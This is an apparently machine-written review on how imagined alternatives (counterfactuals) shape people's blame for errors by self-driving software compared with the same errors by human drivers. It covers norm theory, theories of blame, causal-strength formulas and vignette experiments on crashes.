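# How imagined alternatives shape blame for AI errors and human errors

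## What blame is and how people imagine that things could have gone otherwise

A counterfactual is a thought about how events would have gone had something been different, such as "if only he had checked the brakes." People have such thoughts spontaneously, more often after bad events than after good ones. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how these thoughts relate to regret, causal explanation and blame. Most of that work concerns people judging other people. Now that software does some of the driving and diagnosing, researchers also study how people judge a machine that makes a mistake a person could have made.

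A car hits a pedestrian who is crossing the road on a wet evening. In one version of this case, the driver is a woman; in the other, it is software using cameras. Both detect the pedestrian late and brake too late. The road, the rain, the speed and the injury are the same. Someone who hears either version will probably think of a way the accident could have been avoided, which may differ between the two versions.

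### Four judgements about one crash

A causal judgement concerns how far an agent or event brought the outcome about. The rain contributed here, and worn tyres might have too. Blame is the judgement that an agent deserves moral criticism for the outcome. Nobody thinks that of rain, even though we can say we "blame" it. In *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, Alam and Gill (2026) set this loose usage aside, using the example of a drought that kills someone's grass. They treat blame as a hostile attitude that includes annoyance or anger, while the cognitive accounts they argue against treat it as an unemotional judgement. Both sides agree that blaming starts from a perceived wrong and then depends on intentions, reasons and freedom to act otherwise, which is enough agreement for comparing drivers with software.

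Liability is a legal duty to answer or pay for a harm. It can fall on someone who is not morally at fault. For example, the firm that made the software may have to pay the pedestrian's hospital bills even if every engineer took care. Trust concerns future behavior rather than past harm. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) define it as comfort in making oneself vulnerable to another entity to gain some benefit. A passenger might blame the woman severely and still accept a lift from her next week, or might not blame the software at all and still refuse to ride in the car.

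Studies often don't clearly separate these judgements. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin and colleagues, 2021), 198 participants read six crash stories and scored the driver separately for blame and for causality. The two sets of scores were very similar. People may really blame whatever they see as a strong cause, or the participants may have treated the two scales as one. *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) defines blame as the ascription of responsibility for a transgression, which is broad enough to include a causal claim. This ambiguity matters more for software than for human drivers, because people usually also criticise a driver whose carelessness causes an injury. A participant who marks the car as "to blame" may mean only that a defect caused the crash, as one would say of a burst tyre.

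### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people answer many questions by running something like a mental simulation. People imagine a situation, perhaps change a detail, and see how easily a given outcome follows. They use that ease to judge how strongly the real situation tended to produce the outcome. To test whether A caused B, a person can imagine that A had not happened and check whether B still does.

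In one of their examples, two travellers share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students who answered, 96% said that the second man would be more upset. Both men expected to miss their flights and did, so disappointment cannot explain the difference. The second man would be more upset because it is easier to imagine making up five minutes than thirty.

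The experiment that later researchers cite most is about a fatal crash. Mr Jones, a banking executive, brakes hard, as he often does, for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a teenage boy on drugs rams his car with a truck and kills him. Sixty-two students read that Mr Jones had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore. Another 61 read that he had left early to do chores and driven his regular route. Kahneman and Tversky asked the students to complete the thought "If only..." as the family might have, and sorted their first answers.

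| What the "if only" changed | Unusual route, regular time | Regular route, early departure |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The truck driver's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the number of students, but the pattern holds. Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 changed the unusual detail back to normal. Kahneman and Tversky called this a downhill change, a term borrowed from cross-country skiing, because imagining the norm in place of an exception takes much less effort than the reverse.

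No student wrote that Mr Jones would have driven through unharmed if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. Only about a quarter of the answers removed the drugged driver, whom most people would name as the cause. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by a focus rule, that people mentally change whatever has most of their attention. They tested it with a version that told more about the drugged driver, a boy. Among students speaking for the boy's relatives, 68% removed him, mostly by keeping the car keys away from him. Among those speaking for Mr Jones's relatives, 28% mentioned the boy. By the same rule, a news story that opens with the software should prompt different thoughts from one that opens with the pedestrian, even if both give every fact.

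### Norm theory

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, turned these observations into a general account. They proposed that an event calls up its own alternatives after it happens, some from memory and some made up on the spot, and that people compare the event with these as well as with expectations formed beforehand. They define an abnormal event as one whose alternatives come very easily to mind.

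This is different from an improbable event, as one experiment they describe, by Miller and McFarland, shows. Participants recommended compensation for a man who was shot and severely injured in a robbery. They awarded over $100,000 more when it happened in a shop he had gone to only because his regular one was closed than when it happened in his regular shop. But people judged the chance of being shot to be equally low in both shops.

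*Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) reviews the evidence for several "fault lines", features of events other than unusualness that people tend to change when they imagine alternatives. People tend to undo events that someone could control. When a man gets home too late to save his dying wife because he stopped for a beer and then hit a traffic jam, readers imagine that he hadn't stopped for the beer. They also tend to undo the most recent event. If two players will each win $1,000 if their coins match, and the first tosses heads and the second tosses tails, people blame the second player more, although neither could control the coin. People also undo actions more readily than inactions. In a question that Kahneman and Miller report, 92% of 138 respondents expected more regret from an investor who lost out by switching shares than from one who lost the same sum by not switching.

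*The Impact of Past Behaviour Normality on Regret* (2018) replicated the contrast between exception and routine, repeating three of the classic experiments with 684 people in two preregistered studies. But the tendency to imagine alternatives is stronger in some groups than in others. Maitner and Summerville (2021), in *"What Was Meant to Be" Versus "What Might Have Been"*, found that Arab participants in the United Arab Emirates endorsed counterfactual thoughts less than White Americans did.

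Two further limits bear directly on accidents with machines. Byrne notes that each fault line disappears when the story states another alternative. When readers are told that a gambler who placed an unusually small bet would have done better with a large one, they imagine him placing the large bet rather than his usual medium one. Similarly, if an investigator announces that a different braking setting would have stopped the car, the public may imagine that setting rather than other alternatives. The second limit is that people who read about an event imagine different alternatives from people who take part in it or watch it. People who read about a player failing a timed sum imagine him choosing a different envelope, which was within his control, while people who play the game or watch it wish for more time or for pen and paper. Participants who judge a machine from a vignette, a short written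 case, are in the same position as the readers.

### Undoing an act is not yet blaming the agent

The classic experiments mostly measured imagined alternatives and regret, neither of which reliably indicates blame. Kahneman and Miller asked about two drivers who each pick up a hitch-hiker and get robbed, one who almost never gives lifts and one who often does. Most respondents (88%) expected the first man to feel more regret, but 77% expected other people to criticise the second man more. Byrne describes a father who fails to collect his son from school, so a neighbour drives the boy home and a drunk driver hits them. People imagine that the father had collected his son, but they assign more fault to the drunk driver.

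Still, some evidence suggests that imagined alternatives affect blame. Alam and Gill discuss an experiment about a man whose oxygen tanks contribute to an explosion in his shed that kills a neighbour. Participants blamed him more if he kept the tanks for his business than if he kept them for his daughter, who had a chronic lung disease. One explanation is that people can easily picture a businessman renting a warehouse but find it hard to picture a father sending his child's oxygen away. But the two stories also differ in motive, and a good motive lowers blame under any theory of blame, so the result does not isolate the effect of the imagined alternative. Byrne cites a cleaner case, in which participants heard a lawyer argue about an attack. They blamed the victim more and the attacker less when the lawyer suggested that different behaviour by the victim would have changed the outcome. They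 blamed the victim less and the attacker more when the suggested change would have made no difference to the outcome.

Theories of blame fill the gap by adding questions about what the agent could and should have done.

### Four alternatives to the crash

In the wet-road case an observer can undo the collision in at least four ways.

People may imagine the same agent acting differently, with the woman slowing down for the rain or the software braking a second sooner. This is easy to imagine of the woman because she controlled her speed and her failure to brake came last in the chain of events. It is a little strange to imagine of the software, because an observer who thinks the program would do the same again in the same conditions has to imagine a different program, which really means imagining an engineer acting differently.

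People can also judge an agent by imagining someone else in its place. *If Not Me, Then Who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) gives the example of jurors, who sometimes compare a defendant with what a "reasonable person" would have done. In the paper's experiments, participants read about carpenters, blacksmiths and tailors who build a ship together, and held a contributor more responsible when fewer others could have done the same job. The ships were always built, so the result does not directly extend to cases of harm. After a crash, the obvious replacement for a human driver is a more careful one, while for software it may be any human. People who have ridden in a self-driving car can more easily imagine that software would have stopped in time, but few people had done so when most of the experiments in this report took place.

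People may imagine that a supervisor could have stepped in when someone had the power to intervene, such as a driver who was supposed to watch the software and take over. Even then, the supervisor may not get most of the blame. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study of such cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver.

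Finally, people can imagine a different decision by someone who designed, approved or deployed the vehicle. The manufacturer could have tested more in heavy rain, the regulator could have delayed approval, or the owner could have kept the car at home that evening. In *Who Is to Blame for Crashes Involving Autonomous Vehicles?* (2020), 396 participants assigned blame for vehicle–pedestrian crashes to the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. With full automation, the user received little blame, and the manufacturer and government received a lot. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, however, participants held users of driverless cars responsible despite their lack of control, because they expected users to foresee what might happen. Other people's earlier decisions can also contribute to a human driver's crash, such as when an employer sets a tight delivery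 schedule or a council leaves a crossing unlit, but an observer has to think beyond the driver to consider them.

People could also imagine the pedestrian acting differently. Kahneman and Miller suspected that this is why people blame victims when a story presents the harmful act as a given. People can imagine this alternative in both versions of the crash, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them.

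### Salience and strength

The salience of an alternative is how readily it comes to mind, and its strength is how much it would have changed the outcome. A difference of two or three seconds would have saved Mr Jones's life, so that alternative had full strength, but it had no salience. Kahneman and Miller proposed that people give more causal weight to features whose alternatives come readily to mind than to equally potent features whose alternatives do not. If they are right, salience can distort a judgement even when the observer has every fact.

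Likelihood is different from both of these quantities. *Counterfactual Potency* (Petrocelli, Percy, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) calculates the potency of an imagined alternative by multiplying how likely the "if" part seems by how likely the better outcome seems given the "if". In the paper's four studies, this product predicted judgements of regret, causation and responsibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks it 80% likely that the woman could have been driving more slowly, and 50% likely that this would have spared the pedestrian. The potency is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An alternative scores close to zero if it was certain to work but nobody could have been expected to try it.

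The formula has an awkward consequence in Wu and Gerstenberg's own illustration. If a driver always speeds, the thought "if only he had slowed down" has a low first term, so he should seem less responsible. Respondents who expected more criticism of the driver who habitually picked up hitch-hikers tended toward the opposite judgment. Habit makes an act harder to imagine undone, but it may also make the act look like a settled fault.

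This difficulty is greater with software, because norm theory can be read in two ways. The same program runs on every trip, so its late braking may look routine and bring few alternatives to mind. Or people may expect machines to work properly, so that any failure looks like an exception and they readily imagine the software performing flawlessly. Salience and strength can also differ here. "If only a human had been driving" may be the first thought after the software's crash, yet in that rain a human might well have hit the pedestrian too. Hardly anyone may think of more testing in wet conditions, even if it would almost certainly have prevented the crash.

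The findings on blame are divided. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) cites some studies in which people blame artificial agents less than humans, and others in which they blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Differences in the alternatives people imagine might explain some of that split. To show this, researchers have to establish that people imagine different alternatives after a machine's error than after a person's, and that this difference affects blame. The example of the father who forgot the school run is a reason not to assume that imagining different alternatives changes blame.

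## How theories link imagined alternatives to blame

Imagined alternatives could be linked to blame in three ways. Imagining an alternative might show people that the agent could have prevented the harm. It might make the agent's behaviour look like the main cause of the harm, which leads people to blame the agent. Or people might imagine the alternative only because they already want to blame the agent. Psychologists have built a theory around each possibility, and the theories make conflicting predictions about software.

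### The path model

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a "path model", in which people judge blame by asking a series of questions, and each answer determines what they ask next. An observer notices that an event violates a norm, as when a car hits a pedestrian, and asks whether an agent caused it. If a falling tree had hit the pedestrian, the observer might feel sad or angry but would have nobody to blame. If an agent did cause the event, the observer asks whether the agent did so intentionally.

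For an intentional act, people consider the agent's reasons. They blame a driver far less for ramming a parked car to avoid hitting a child than for ramming it out of revenge. For an unintentional act, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the harm and then whether the agent had the capacity to prevent it. Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm as well as being physically able to stop it. Malle and colleagues put obligation before capacity because people usually need less information to judge it. Someone who hears that a car killed a pedestrian already knows that drivers have a duty to avoid this, but to judge whether this driver could have stopped, they need to know what she could see, how fast she was going and how good her brakes were.

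Imagined alternatives matter most when people judge capacity, or what else the agent could reasonably have done. This is a separate question from what caused the harm. For example, a medical condition may have caused someone's obesity, but others may still blame that person if a change of diet would have counteracted it. Malle and colleagues also cite an experiment by Creyer and Gürhan (1997), in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when putting on seat belts was a salient alternative. In a study by Catellani and colleagues (2004), people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently judged the attack more preventable and blamed her more.

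The order of the questions is only a default. Someone who hears about a school shooting, for example, knows at once that a person did it, on purpose and without a good reason. But Malle and colleagues think that people generally keep track of their answers, because others expect them to justify blame. It is acceptable to call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but much less acceptable to blame someone without giving grounds. When Malle and colleagues wrote, most of the evidence covered single steps or parts of the path, and the first tests of the whole model came from their own laboratory.

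In the wet-road case, the woman caused the collision unintentionally and had a duty to avoid it, so how much blame she gets depends on whether she could have stopped. With the software, observers must first decide whether it can be blamed at all. According to the path model, people only blame an agent that can understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why they excuse infants. An observer who thinks that software cannot do this has no reason to ask what it could have done, but may still blame the manufacturer, since an agent in the model can be a group. An observer who does accept the software as an agent will go on to ask whether it could have stopped, and may think that a machine with several cameras and no distractions was better able to do so than the woman was.

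Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, tested a simplified path model on 2,647 people, who read about a taxi driver or a self-driving car that hit another car. The researchers varied whether the agent intended the crash, wanted it, could foresee it, was capable of preventing it and tried to prevent it. People assigned less blame when the agent could not have foreseen the crash, as the model predicts, and when it had tried to prevent it. Intention raised blame by about 12 points out of 100 for the human driver but only 6 for the self-driving car.

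Participants blamed agents that could not have prevented the crash 4.6 points more than agents that could have. This is a problem for the path model, which predicts the opposite and gives imagined alternatives their main role in judgments of capacity. Participants may have thought that an incapable driver or car should not have been on the road, which is also an imagined alternative, but an earlier one. The study's design may also have contributed. It crossed every factor with every other, so some participants read about an agent that wanted a crash, did not intend it and tried to stop it.

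### Culpable control

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, criticised earlier step-by-step theories for describing how a rational observer should assign blame. His theory starts from control, which he defines as the freedom to bring about what one wants and avoid what one does not want. An agent with fewer options has less control. Observers judge how freely the agent chose its behaviour, how much the behaviour contributed to the harm, and how far the agent wanted and foresaw the harm.

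So far this is compatible with the path model. But Alicke adds that people react emotionally as soon as they hear about a harm, both to the evidence and to irrelevant facts such as the agent's reputation, attractiveness or social group. A negative reaction puts them into a mode he calls blame validation, in which they exaggerate the agent's control, accept weaker evidence or look for information that supports blame. They blame by default and often make too little allowance for excuses. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) kept this view in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, describing blame as automatic and able to overwhelm the tendency to forgive.

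Alicke's best-known evidence, from *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), is about a driver who has an accident while speeding home. People named the driver as the primary cause more often if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present for his parents, even though his motive does not change how much his speed contributed to the accident.

If control means having options, people who exaggerate an agent's control must also exaggerate the agent's options. They may readily imagine the man with the cocaine slowing down, while accepting that the man with the present was in a rush. In the path model, people blame an agent because they see that the agent could have acted differently, whereas in Alicke's model the wish to blame comes first and leads them to see those alternatives. Both models predict that people who think of more alternatives will blame more,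 so finding that correlation does not help to choose between them.

The theory also leaves open whether people would blame software more or less than the woman. Alicke thinks that people overestimate how much control humans have, which would increase the blame she receives. But people who distrust machines will react negatively to the software before considering any evidence.

*Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments that removed the motive to blame, since the actors neither meant harm nor did anything immoral. Participants rated actors who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant actors who behaved identically, and they thought of more ways the knowledgeable actors could have changed the outcome. A mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether an effect runs through a measured variable, suggested that these thoughts raised the causal ratings.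 The analysis cannot prove this, since something else may have raised both. Elizabeth Gilbert, who worked on the experiments, contrasts this "bottom-up" process with the "top-down" one in which people start from a moral judgement. If the same process applies to machines, people should think of more alternatives for the software once they learn that its cameras had registered the pedestrian seconds before impact.

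Both processes may operate together. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that blame may depend on counterfactual thinking and causal reasoning in a loop, with influence in both directions. Imagined alternatives might also bias people who don't want to blame anyone. *"Blaming the Victim" Under Memory Load* points out that people sometimes need to suppress or discount a counterfactual, which may take mental effort.

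*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame because blaming has downsides for the critic, the accused and the community. Blaming a self-driving car has fewer of these downsides, since the car can't argue back or resent an unfair accusation. If the argument is right, people may check their reasons less carefully when they blame the car than when they blame a human driver.

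### Why abnormal events look like causes

In both the path model and Alicke's theory, people judge whether the agent caused the harm, and imagined alternatives may influence that judgement too. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but people call only the spark a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain this by which alternatives people consider. A student who fails a test is much more likely to think about what would have happened if she had drunk less the night before than if a lion had eaten her teacher, although either would have spared her the grade.

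One experiment used a story about a philosophy department where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has nothing to write down an important message with. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (5.2) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8), even though the problem would not have arisen if either of them had left a pen behind.

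According to Hitchcock and Knobe, when something abnormal happens, people consider what would have happened if things had been normal. If the outcome would have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause. They may never consider what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen, because it was normal for her to take one. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is sensible because it usually identifies what is worth changing. The department would do better to make professors follow the rule than to stop assistants from taking pens they are entitled to.

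An event can be abnormal because it is rare, because it breaks a rule or because something is not working properly. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people combine these into a single sense of how normal an event is. In a later version of the pen story, from 2009, professors always took pens, although this was against the rules, and assistants never did, although they were allowed to. Participants still tended to call the professor, rather than the assistant, the cause. So people may regard a program that always brakes late in the rain as abnormal, however often it happens, because cars are supposed to stop for pedestrians.

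Alicke would say that people call the professor a cause because they blame him. But abnormality also affects causal judgements about objects that nobody blames. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment about a battery that short-circuits if two wires touch it at once. People judged a wire to be more of a cause if it was not supposed to touch the battery.

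### A formula for causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that someone who wonders whether C caused an outcome imagines many versions of the situation. In some versions C does not happen, and the person checks whether the outcome would have failed to occur. In others C does happen, and the person checks whether that would have been enough for the outcome. The causal strength of C is the share of checks that come out positive:

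strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the chance that the outcome does not occur if C is absent and everything else stays as it was. Sufficiency is the chance that the outcome occurs if C is present and other events are free to vary. The two P terms stand for how often a person imagines C absent or present. Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine an event more often the more normal it seems, so the P terms need not match real frequencies.

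Suppose a car can brake automatically and its driver can also brake, so a crash happens only if both fail, and this time both do. Observers expect the car to fail 10% of the time and the driver 40% of the time. In 90% of the versions they imagine, the car brakes and there is no crash, so its failure was necessary. In the other 10%, the car fails, and there is a 40% chance that the driver also fails and a crash follows. The car's failure therefore scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. By the same method, the driver's failure scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. People should judge the car's failure to be the greater cause because it was less expected, even though the crash required both failures.

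The gap between the two scores equals the gap between the two expected failure rates, here 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The prediction therefore depends only on whose failure people find more abnormal. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| What observers think | Weight on car failing | Weight on driver failing | Car's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
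| The car's braking is almost perfect | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.994 | 0.604 |
| The car often fails | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The driver has a strict duty to watch the road | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.955 |

The last row shows a weakness in applying the formula. Drivers who rely on automatic braking may often stop paying attention, which makes their failure statistically normal, but it is abnormal in another sense because they are supposed to pay attention. Icard and colleagues do not say exactly how people combine these two kinds of norm. Until someone measures this, we cannot use the formula to predict whether people will see the car or the inattentive driver as the greater cause.

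The prediction reverses if either failure alone would have been enough. For example, the car's software and the driver might both accelerate into a junction. Each mistake is sufficient for the crash but not necessary, so the formula reduces to P(C present). If observers expect this mistake from the car 10% of the time and from the driver 40% of the time, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, and the car's less expected mistake should seem less of a cause.

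Icard and colleagues tested this reversal in two experiments, the first with four stories about broken rules and the second with four about unlikely events. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector, and Billy either is or is not supposed to be there. Some participants read that the detector goes off only when it detects two people, and others read that one person is enough. The numbers are average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the agent or event caused the outcome.

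| | Both causes needed: normal | Both causes needed: abnormal | Either cause enough: normal | Either cause enough: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules (426 people) | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Unlikely events (370 people) | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

A theory in which blame drives causal judgement does not easily explain the right-hand side of the table. Billy deserves more blame for breaking a rule however the detector works, but people rated him as less of a cause when one person was enough to trigger it.

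The formula also predicts that, if both causes are needed, breaking a norm raises an agent's causal rating more when the other agent has broken one too. Gill and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 participants. Breaking a moral norm raised the agent's rating by 2.75 points if the other agent had also broken one, and by 2.30 points if not. In a second experiment, 3,000 people read about the organs of an alien or the wires of a machine. A malfunction raised a part's rating by 1.55 points if the other part had also malfunctioned, and by 0.98 points if not. The effect was smaller for parts than for people, although the stories also differed in other ways. Gill and colleagues conclude that people do not divide a fixed amount of causation among causes. If that holds for cars, a person who comes to see the software as more of a cause will not necessarily see the driver as less of one by the same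 amount.

These experiments measured causal judgements, and theories of blame differ on how much those judgements matter. In the path model, even a modest causal contribution leads an observer to consider intention, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.64 might have little effect on blame. In Alicke's theory, people judge causal control by degree, and more control means more blame, so the same difference should affect blame. The experiments also do not show that people imagine many versions of an event. Icard and colleagues say their results fit this process but do not test it directly.

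### Simulating what would have happened

Icard's formula treats a cause as either present or absent, whereas a real collision depends on speeds and distances. Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) developed the counterfactual simulation model for cases like this. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, extends the model to a person and an AI that share the driving, and explains how it works for billiard balls. Suppose one ball knocks another into a pocket. A physics simulation reruns the shot many times with the first ball missing or in a slightly different position, and with some randomness in each run. The more often the second ball misses the pocket, the more people are expected to say that the first ball caused it to go in. The model predicts people's judgements about such scenes accurately.

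When researchers apply the model to people, they change a decision instead of removing an object. They also have to represent what the person knew, since a decision that looks foolish afterwards may have been reasonable at the time. Later versions predict judgements of responsibility by combining the simulations with guesses about the person's intentions.

To simulate the wet-road crash, an observer also needs something to put in place of the software's late braking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the observer reruns the crash 100 times with each replacement. The pedestrian escapes in 90 runs if flawless software is driving, in 30 if an ordinary person is driving, and in none if another copy of the same software is driving. The software's failure then gets a score of 0.9, 0.3 or 0 for the same crash, depending on the replacement. Hitchcock and Knobe's account suggests that people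 choose whatever replacement seems normal.

Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilding experiments suggest that people also consider how replaceable an agent is, meaning how many others would have produced the same result. If most drivers would have hit the pedestrian, the woman should seem less responsible. Software is unusual because every car of the same model runs the same program. Replacing one of these cars with another would not change the result, so the software may seem highly replaceable. But someone who imagines a rival company's car or a human driver instead may conclude the opposite.

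### Two opposite predictions about software

These theories predict that people will blame software more than a human driver if its mistake makes them imagine a machine that does not make mistakes. In most simulations, such a machine would have saved the pedestrian. Imagining it makes the real car's failure look abnormal, which raises the car's score in Icard's formula when the crash needed more than one failure. In the path model, imagining it suggests that the car had the capacity to stop. People hold a human driver to a more forgiving standard, because most people know how hard it is to see a pedestrian on a wet evening.

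People should blame software less if they think it could not have acted differently. In that case, the car lacked the capacity to prevent the crash under the path model and had little control under Alicke's theory, while the woman had more capacity and more control.

Someone may believe both that the car could not have braked sooner and that the manufacturer could have built a car that would. That person will blame the car very little and the manufacturer a lot. People would therefore seem lenient about machine errors in a study that measured only blame for the car, but harsh in one that combined blame for the car and its maker. Someone may also rate the car's failure as the greater cause because it was unexpected, yet blame the driver more because only she could have chosen to act differently.

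### Explanations that need no counterfactuals

People might also treat software and human drivers differently for reasons unrelated to the alternatives they imagine. One possible reason is mind perception, the degree to which people think a thing can plan and control itself, or have feelings. People who think software has no mind may not blame it. Stojilović and colleagues cite research in which people's blame of an AI depended on the cognitive abilities they saw in it. People may also expect machines to be perfect and blame them for falling short, without thinking about how the crash could have gone differently. Or they may dislike machines, or dislike letting them make dangerous decisions.

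These explanations are hard to separate from the counterfactual one. A person who expects perfection can easily imagine it. Alicke's theory implies that a person who dislikes machines may look for things the machine could have done better. Describing software as an agent that plans and weighs options makes it seem to have more of a mind and also increases the number of things it could have done. If researchers only ask participants which alternatives they thought of and how much they blame the car, all four explanations could account for the same correlation.

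A better test would give everyone the same alternative, such as that the pedestrian would have survived if the woman, or the software, had braked half a second sooner. As Byrne observed, an alternative stated in a story tends to displace the ones people would have imagined themselves. The difference in blame between the software and the woman should therefore shrink if it arises because people imagine different alternatives, but stay about the same if it arises because they dislike machines or see less mind in them.

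The idea that people expect perfection from software needs a different test, because they could hold it to a higher standard even when they read about the same alternative. Researchers could keep the software's mistake the same and vary whether perfect braking would have saved the pedestrian. People should blame the software equally in both versions if they blame it for being imperfect, but less when perfect braking would have been too late if they blame it because they can imagine the pedestrian surviving. The study would also need a version with the woman in place of the software, since people may blame any agent less for a harm that nobody could have prevented. A larger drop in blame for the software than for the woman would be the informative result.

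The reversal that Icard and colleagues found offers a further test, at least for causal judgements. When either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause a crash, their formula predicts that people will see an unexpected mistake by the software as less of a cause than an expected one. Disliking machines, or demanding perfection from them, would give people no reason to judge this way.

Mind perception is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the path model also requires an agent that understands norms and can foresee harm. Evidence that people blame software more when it seems to have a mind would therefore support both explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to change how much mind people see in the software while keeping its possible actions the same, for instance by describing it as having feelings without giving it another way to avoid the crash.

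## Experiments comparing a machine with a person who makes the same mistake

In a single-agent comparison, researchers write two versions of a story about a mistake, differing only in who makes it. For the wet-road crash, participants would be randomly assigned to read about either the woman or the software, half to each, and everyone would rate how much blame the driver deserves. Because assignment is random, a difference in average blame that is too large to be luck must come from the change of driver. Participants also can't adjust their ratings to look even-handed, because each of them reads only one version.

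Researchers don't control the details participants add to the story. Someone who reads that the software braked too late may picture a dirty camera, a company in a hurry or a car that always performed badly in the rain. Someone who reads about the woman will picture other things. These guesses contribute to the difference in blame, along with all the other differences between a person and a machine.

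### A small extra penalty for cars

Early studies of car accidents had conflicting results. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for accidents such as injuring pedestrians, and a 2020 study in which people blamed self-driving cars more, particularly when the harm was severe.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado tested whether the difficulty of a driving situation affects blame. In their first study, 198 participants read about mistakes in either simple or complex situations. They blamed machines more than people, and they blamed both less when the situation was complex. A second study, with 317 participants, added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations,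 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Machines again got more blame overall, although the result for simple situations was inconclusive.

Participants blamed machines more than people in both complex and novel situations. The researchers had reason to expect more blame for machines in complex situations but less in novel ones, because software is good at fast calculation and people are good at improvising.

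Participants blamed the machine more even though they rated the same situations as harder for a machine and thought a machine more likely than a person to make a mistake, so the extra blame did not come from a belief that machines drive better. They answered the question about likelihood after reading five stories about crashes, which may have influenced their answer. These results fit poorly with one version of the counterfactual explanation, because in norm theory a failure that people expect should bring fewer alternatives to mind than a surprising one. If imagined alternatives explain the extra blame, participants must have compared the machine with what it ought to do rather than with what they thought it usually does. Franklin and colleagues considered a similar idea, that people hold machines to a higher standard even while thinking them less competent, but had no data to test it.

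In the much larger experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, the penalty was small. Participants played the part of an investigator and first read a deliberately vague account of a collision at a busy junction. They gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant who judged the car would give more blame than one who judged the driver about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

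Participants then received five pieces of evidence, such as whether the driver had foreseen the crash, and judged again. Average blame rose from 61.9 to 72.9, and the gap between the car and the driver disappeared. People may have first filled in the vague story with different guesses about the car and the driver, which the evidence then replaced. But five strong pieces of evidence could also have outweighed a small prejudice. No group judged twice without the evidence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence from any effect of judging again.

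Blame depended heavily on whether there was evidence that the agent had tried to avoid the crash, which the researchers call "prevention effort". They argued that people who learn of such an effort can infer that the agent foresaw the crash and was able to prevent it. In the 14 of the experiment's 64 versions that drew the most blame, the agent made no effort. The least blame (42.8) went to a human driver who could have prevented the crash and tried to, but had not wanted, intended or foreseen it.

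A theory based only on imagined alternatives does not obviously predict this result, because people can easily imagine a capable driver's failed attempt succeeding. Participants may instead have treated the effort as a sign of good will, which lowers blame whatever alternatives come to mind.

The largest difference was in how participants rated the taxi company. They gave it 68.4 points when its car drove itself and 34.8 when it employed a driver. This 34-point gap is eight times the initial gap between the car and the driver.

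### The stopped bus

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found a case in which people blamed the human more than the machine. They asked 206 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine riding in a vehicle that meets six kinds of hazard. Half were told that an advanced computer system was driving, and half that an experienced driver was. Both had "an impeccable safety record". In one scenario, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Depending on the version, it hits nothing, hits a parked car, or hits a parked car and injures the participant.

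The wording was otherwise the same for both drivers. By contrast, an earlier study mentioned by Zhang and colleagues described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human driver's as "inattentiveness". People may blame a malfunctioning machine and an inattentive person differently for reasons that have nothing to do with one being a machine.

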